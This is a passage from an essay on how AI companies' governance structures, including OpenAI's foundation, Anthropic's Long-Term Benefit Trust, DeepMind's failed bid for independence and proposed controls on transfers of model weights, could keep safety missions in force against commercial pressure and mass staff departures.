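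Foundations control many companies in Europe, and *Amoral Drift* cites research that finds such companies fairly profitable. They seem to resist commercial pressure better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers, which is difficult at OpenAI because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board. The OpenAI Foundation may also often have to choose between profit and its mission. The foundation that controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, one of the best-known examples, rarely has to, because it needs the company's profits to pay for medical research.

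### Google DeepMind's attempt to become independent

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business from the start, which gave officials legal grounds to keep the nonprofit in control. DeepMind, by contrast, tried to gain independence when Google already owned it.

Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. The founders won a promise of an ethics board, but Google never published its members' names. The founders later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. One of the options resembled a nonprofit. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

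DeepMind had little leverage over Google, which owned its shares, code and models and supplied its compute. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and nearly all of its £266 million in revenue came from other companies in Google's group. An independent DeepMind would have needed about £740 million a year from other sources, or from Google on Google's terms. Individual researchers could easily have found other jobs, but there is no public evidence that another company offered to hire the whole team and give it enough compute to continue its work, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff.

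DeepMind's employees have since had trouble influencing Google from inside. In August 2024 *Time* magazine reported that nearly 200 of them, about 5 per cent, had signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. Six months later, Google revised its published principles to remove a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

DeepMind's founders had their best chance to secure its independence before the sale, when they could still refuse. A start-up in that position could write its safety controls into the sale agreement and give someone outside the buyer the right to enforce them.

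### Who can enforce a mission in court?

Fried and Reiter cite a concern that attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to supervise charities closely. Donors cannot easily take their place, because Delaware does not let them sue over how directors run a nonprofit.

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI's nonprofit $38 million, argued that his gifts created a charitable trust. He said OpenAI broke that trust by moving its intellectual property and employees into a for-profit company in return for a stake in that company. AP reported that he wanted Altman removed from the board and damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm.

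On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims the same day. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Appeals there often take a year or more, and he would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court considered his main argument.

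The case shows how hard it is for an outsider to act after assets have moved. OpenAI moved its staff into the for-profit structure in 2019, but Musk claimed he realised what had happened only in late 2022. The jury never reached the question of whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, which was the closest the case came to holding a recipient responsible for what it received. The judge kept most arguments about AI safety out of the trial, so even a victory for Musk might have settled who should own OpenAI's assets but not how to use them safely.

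Courts will usually defer to the directors of a public benefit corporation, as they do to those of ordinary companies. Fried and Reiter add that OpenAI Group's directors would not normally owe damages even if a court ruled against them, unless they had a personal conflict of interest.

Anthropic's listing has increased the number of people who can sue its directors. At a listed company, owning $2 million of stock is enough to sue, which is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83. Many current and former employees probably own that much. A researcher who resigned over safety could therefore sue, though she would probably lose unless the directors had ignored the mission almost completely.

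### Anthropic's trust and its override

According to Anthropic's filing, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can remove the directors they have chosen but have no authority over daily management or strategy (cited in Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Before the listing, the trust had no veto over a sale of major assets and was entitled only to five days' notice of certain large transactions. Copying a model's weights can take only minutes, so the notice is useful only if it comes before the weights are transferred.

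The trust's legal advisers explained in 2023, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a large enough majority of stockholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent. They called this a "failsafe" and said the required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. Anthropic did not publish its size.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version of the charter, concluded that Anthropic could not disempower the trust while the trust's special stock existed. The two accounts are compatible because the charter protected the stock, but the override could change the trust that held it.

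The listing seems to have moved this power from investors to people inside the company. The founders own roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic, based on figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But their special share gives them a majority of general votes that issuing more stock cannot dilute. Public investors cannot win any vote that includes this share if the founders oppose them. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, that power now belongs mainly to people the company would struggle to replace.

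Such an override could make a mass departure less likely. Employees who disliked a decision by the trust's directors could try to change the trust while keeping their jobs and shares. They would need the founders' support, but they might well get it in a dispute like the one at OpenAI in 2023. The trust would then lose the dispute even if nobody threatened to leave.

Lichtenberg reports that the founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it, while the trust's share has no expiry date. If five founders left to start a competitor, the other two would lose their majority of general votes, and the trust would still choose most of the board. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who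 runs a national security think tank. They may be well suited to choosing a new chief executive, but they would need technical advice to judge whether a model was dangerous.

### Are self-appointed guardians a danger?

People usually worry that a board such as the OpenAI Foundation's will give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter argue that it may also do too much. They use the term "guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Guardians answer to nobody, and a goal such as benefiting humanity is too vague to measure their performance against. They can therefore harm both investors and their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

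The main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever agreed to let a board of independent directors protect the company's social mission and brand, but kept control of operations and finances. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about 20 years.

In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever's market value fell by more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls permanently. The directors had therefore ended up with the opposite of what they wanted. (Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

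Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors put the whole company at risk, and most of them lost their seats. Many of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors. Anthropic had avoided such a crisis, perhaps because investors could dismiss its guardians, though Fried and Reiter admit they do not know why.

Three companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Anthropic's record was very short. On 14 April 2026, less than three weeks before the date on Fried and Reiter's paper, Anthropic announced the appointment that first gave the trust's directors a board majority.

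Another explanation for the two failures is that the guardians could make a decision but did not control what others needed to get around it. Unilever had enough control of the business to supply the licensee, and Microsoft had the compute and the licence that OpenAI's staff would have needed. Guardians with a say over those resources might have achieved more. But giving them that say only partly answers Fried and Reiter, because it would also let a reckless guardian do more harm.

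They argue that an override restrains guardians even if nobody uses it, because guardians who fear dismissal will avoid unreasonable decisions. They also expect investors to leave guardians alone when humanity is really at risk, since dismissing them would invite public criticism and government intervention.

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic has not publicly shown that the trust can do anything stockholders dislike. An override returns the final decision to the people whose profit motive the guardians are meant to check. Fried and Reiter accept that an override makes guardians less able to pursue the mission, so the disagreement is largely about how obvious a danger will be.

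If tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a deadly virus, most investors would probably support a halt. Guardians will often have weaker evidence, while the lost sales are certain. Suppose, for illustration, that guardians order ten halts. Seven are justified, but the danger is obvious to investors in only two of those. If investors reverse the other eight halts, they correct three mistakes and undo five good decisions. An investor override will tend to work badly whenever guardians know more about the danger than investors do.

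A better rule would let investors replace the guardians after a delay of perhaps a year, but not cancel a halt the guardians had already ordered. Investors could then remove persistently reckless guardians, but could not reverse an unpopular safety decision in time to profit from it. Another possibility is to let a court or an independent panel remove guardians for serious misconduct.

### Consent before weights leave the company

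A board could require its safety committee's consent before anyone transfers model weights outside the company. OpenAI partly has this control, since its Foundation can block a sale of material assets. A stronger rule would explicitly mention model weights and cover every way of transferring them, including non-exclusive licences. It would also require consent to waive legal claims against a departing team.

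Developers often run their models on rented servers, so the committee could not review each copy. It could approve a list of data centres in advance and examine only transfers to other places or to companies that would control the copy themselves.

The requirement would be strongest in the company's charter, because Delaware courts can treat a transaction that breaches the charter as void. The company could also encrypt its stored weights and give the safety committee part of the key, so that managers could not open the files alone. An outside custodian would need to hold a copy of the committee's part in case the committee lost it. Encryption would protect stored files better than models in use, because servers normally have to decrypt a model to run it.

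Of all these designs, a consent requirement has the best chance of binding whoever receives the assets. The committee can refuse a transfer unless the recipient accepts safety conditions like those a licence can contain. But the requirement would not affect thieves, copies a partner already holds, or the know-how of people who resign.

### Shares that reward staff for respecting the mission

*Amoral Drift* considers share awards tied to safety. They would need a trustworthy judge, and the paper suggests an outside referee modelled on Anthropic's trust. It cites research showing that executives nearly always meet the environmental and social targets in their pay plans, so boards may be setting easy ones.

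It also discusses a form of low-cost debt that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. Suppose the conversion increased the number of shares by 10 per cent. An employee with $20 million of shares would lose about $1.8 million if the company's value stayed the same and the cancelled debt was negligible. But she would still gain if dropping the mission raised the company's value by more than 10 per cent. The debt would have to convert into a very large number of shares to discourage staff from pressing for the most profitable changes.

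Neither plan does much to stop a rival from hiring the staff, because the rival can pay them for what they lose. A board might do better by protecting staff from the cost of its decisions. For example, it could promise them extra shares if a safety halt reduced the value of those they already held. A researcher who lost $2 million in a halt would receive $2 million in new shares, so she would have less reason to oppose the halt or leave. Other shareholders would bear the cost, and the company would need to cap the promise so that staff did not profit from unnecessary halts.

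Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale of shares in its listing, according to Zinner, so it can afford generous counter-offers to keep staff. But the listing also lets employees sell their vested shares much more easily, which may make it easier for them to resign.

### Agreeing with staff before a crisis

A board could also agree with its staff in advance on when it may halt a model or dismiss the chief executive. The agreement might require an outside lawyer to review the evidence and the board to explain its decision to employees within two days. In return, staff would wait 30 days before resigning together and hold a secret ballot before publishing any joint threat to leave. No leading AI developer appears to have such an agreement.

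Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because employees who were angry enough could ignore their promise. It would still be useful because it would change what staff expect of each other, and a mass departure depends on those expectations. If everyone knows that a ballot and an explanation are coming, each employee has a reason to wait. An agreement would also have given OpenAI's directors a chance to find out, before November 2023, which reasons for dismissing the chief executive would be acceptable to staff.

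Published safety policies already set some rules in advance, but companies can change them. Anthropic used to pause work on a model that it could classify as dangerous. As Fried and Reiter note, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. Staff might trust an agreement more if changing it required an employee vote. Anthropic's Class E stock, which gives employees votes on a few matters, could provide a way to hold such a vote.

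### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI wanted to avoid a final race in which developers had no time for safety precautions.

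Most controls try to keep staff, weights and compute in place, but this promise would send them to a company that OpenAI's board considered safe. If staff were going to leave anyway, the board might limit the damage by arranging a merger with a careful competitor, on terms that kept its safety rules in force. OpenAI's directors considered something like this in 2023, when they discussed a merger with Anthropic.

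The promise has serious weaknesses. It does not specify who would decide whether a rival shares OpenAI's values or has passed the threshold, and it leaves the details to later agreements, so outsiders would struggle to enforce it. OpenAI's shareholders and suppliers would probably resist helping a competitor, and competition authorities might object to a merger of two leading developers.

Employees might also refuse to go. Their shares in OpenAI could lose much of their value, and companies that had made no such promise would be eager to hire them. The board would therefore need to negotiate pay and jobs with the other company before announcing the decision. The promise would be more useful if several developers made it to each other, agreed on a panel to judge when it applied, and settled in advance how staff would exchange their shares.

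### The designs compared

| Design | Status | Makes departure less likely? | Makes departure less damaging? | Binds whoever receives the assets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable ownership under the attorneys general's conditions | In force at OpenAI since October 2025 | Little | Partly, because the Foundation keeps its shares and can block asset sales | No |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | In force at Anthropic | Little | Partly, because it would still choose most directors if the founders left | No |
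| Override of the trust | At Anthropic, apparently now held by founders and employees | Yes, because they can change the trust instead of leaving | No | No |
| Legal independence for a unit of a larger company | Google ended DeepMind's bid in 2021 | Unclear | Little, unless the unit has its own compute | No |
| Consent to transfers of weights | Partly in force at OpenAI, otherwise a proposal | No | Yes, for the weights | Yes, if the recipient has to accept conditions |
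| Shares linked to the mission | Proposal | Somewhat, but rivals can match them | Little | No |
| Prior agreement with staff | Proposal | Yes, if staff trust it | Slightly, because the board gains time | No |
| Promise to assist a rival | In OpenAI's 2018 charter, never used | No | Possibly, by sending resources to a careful company | Only if the recipient agrees to terms |
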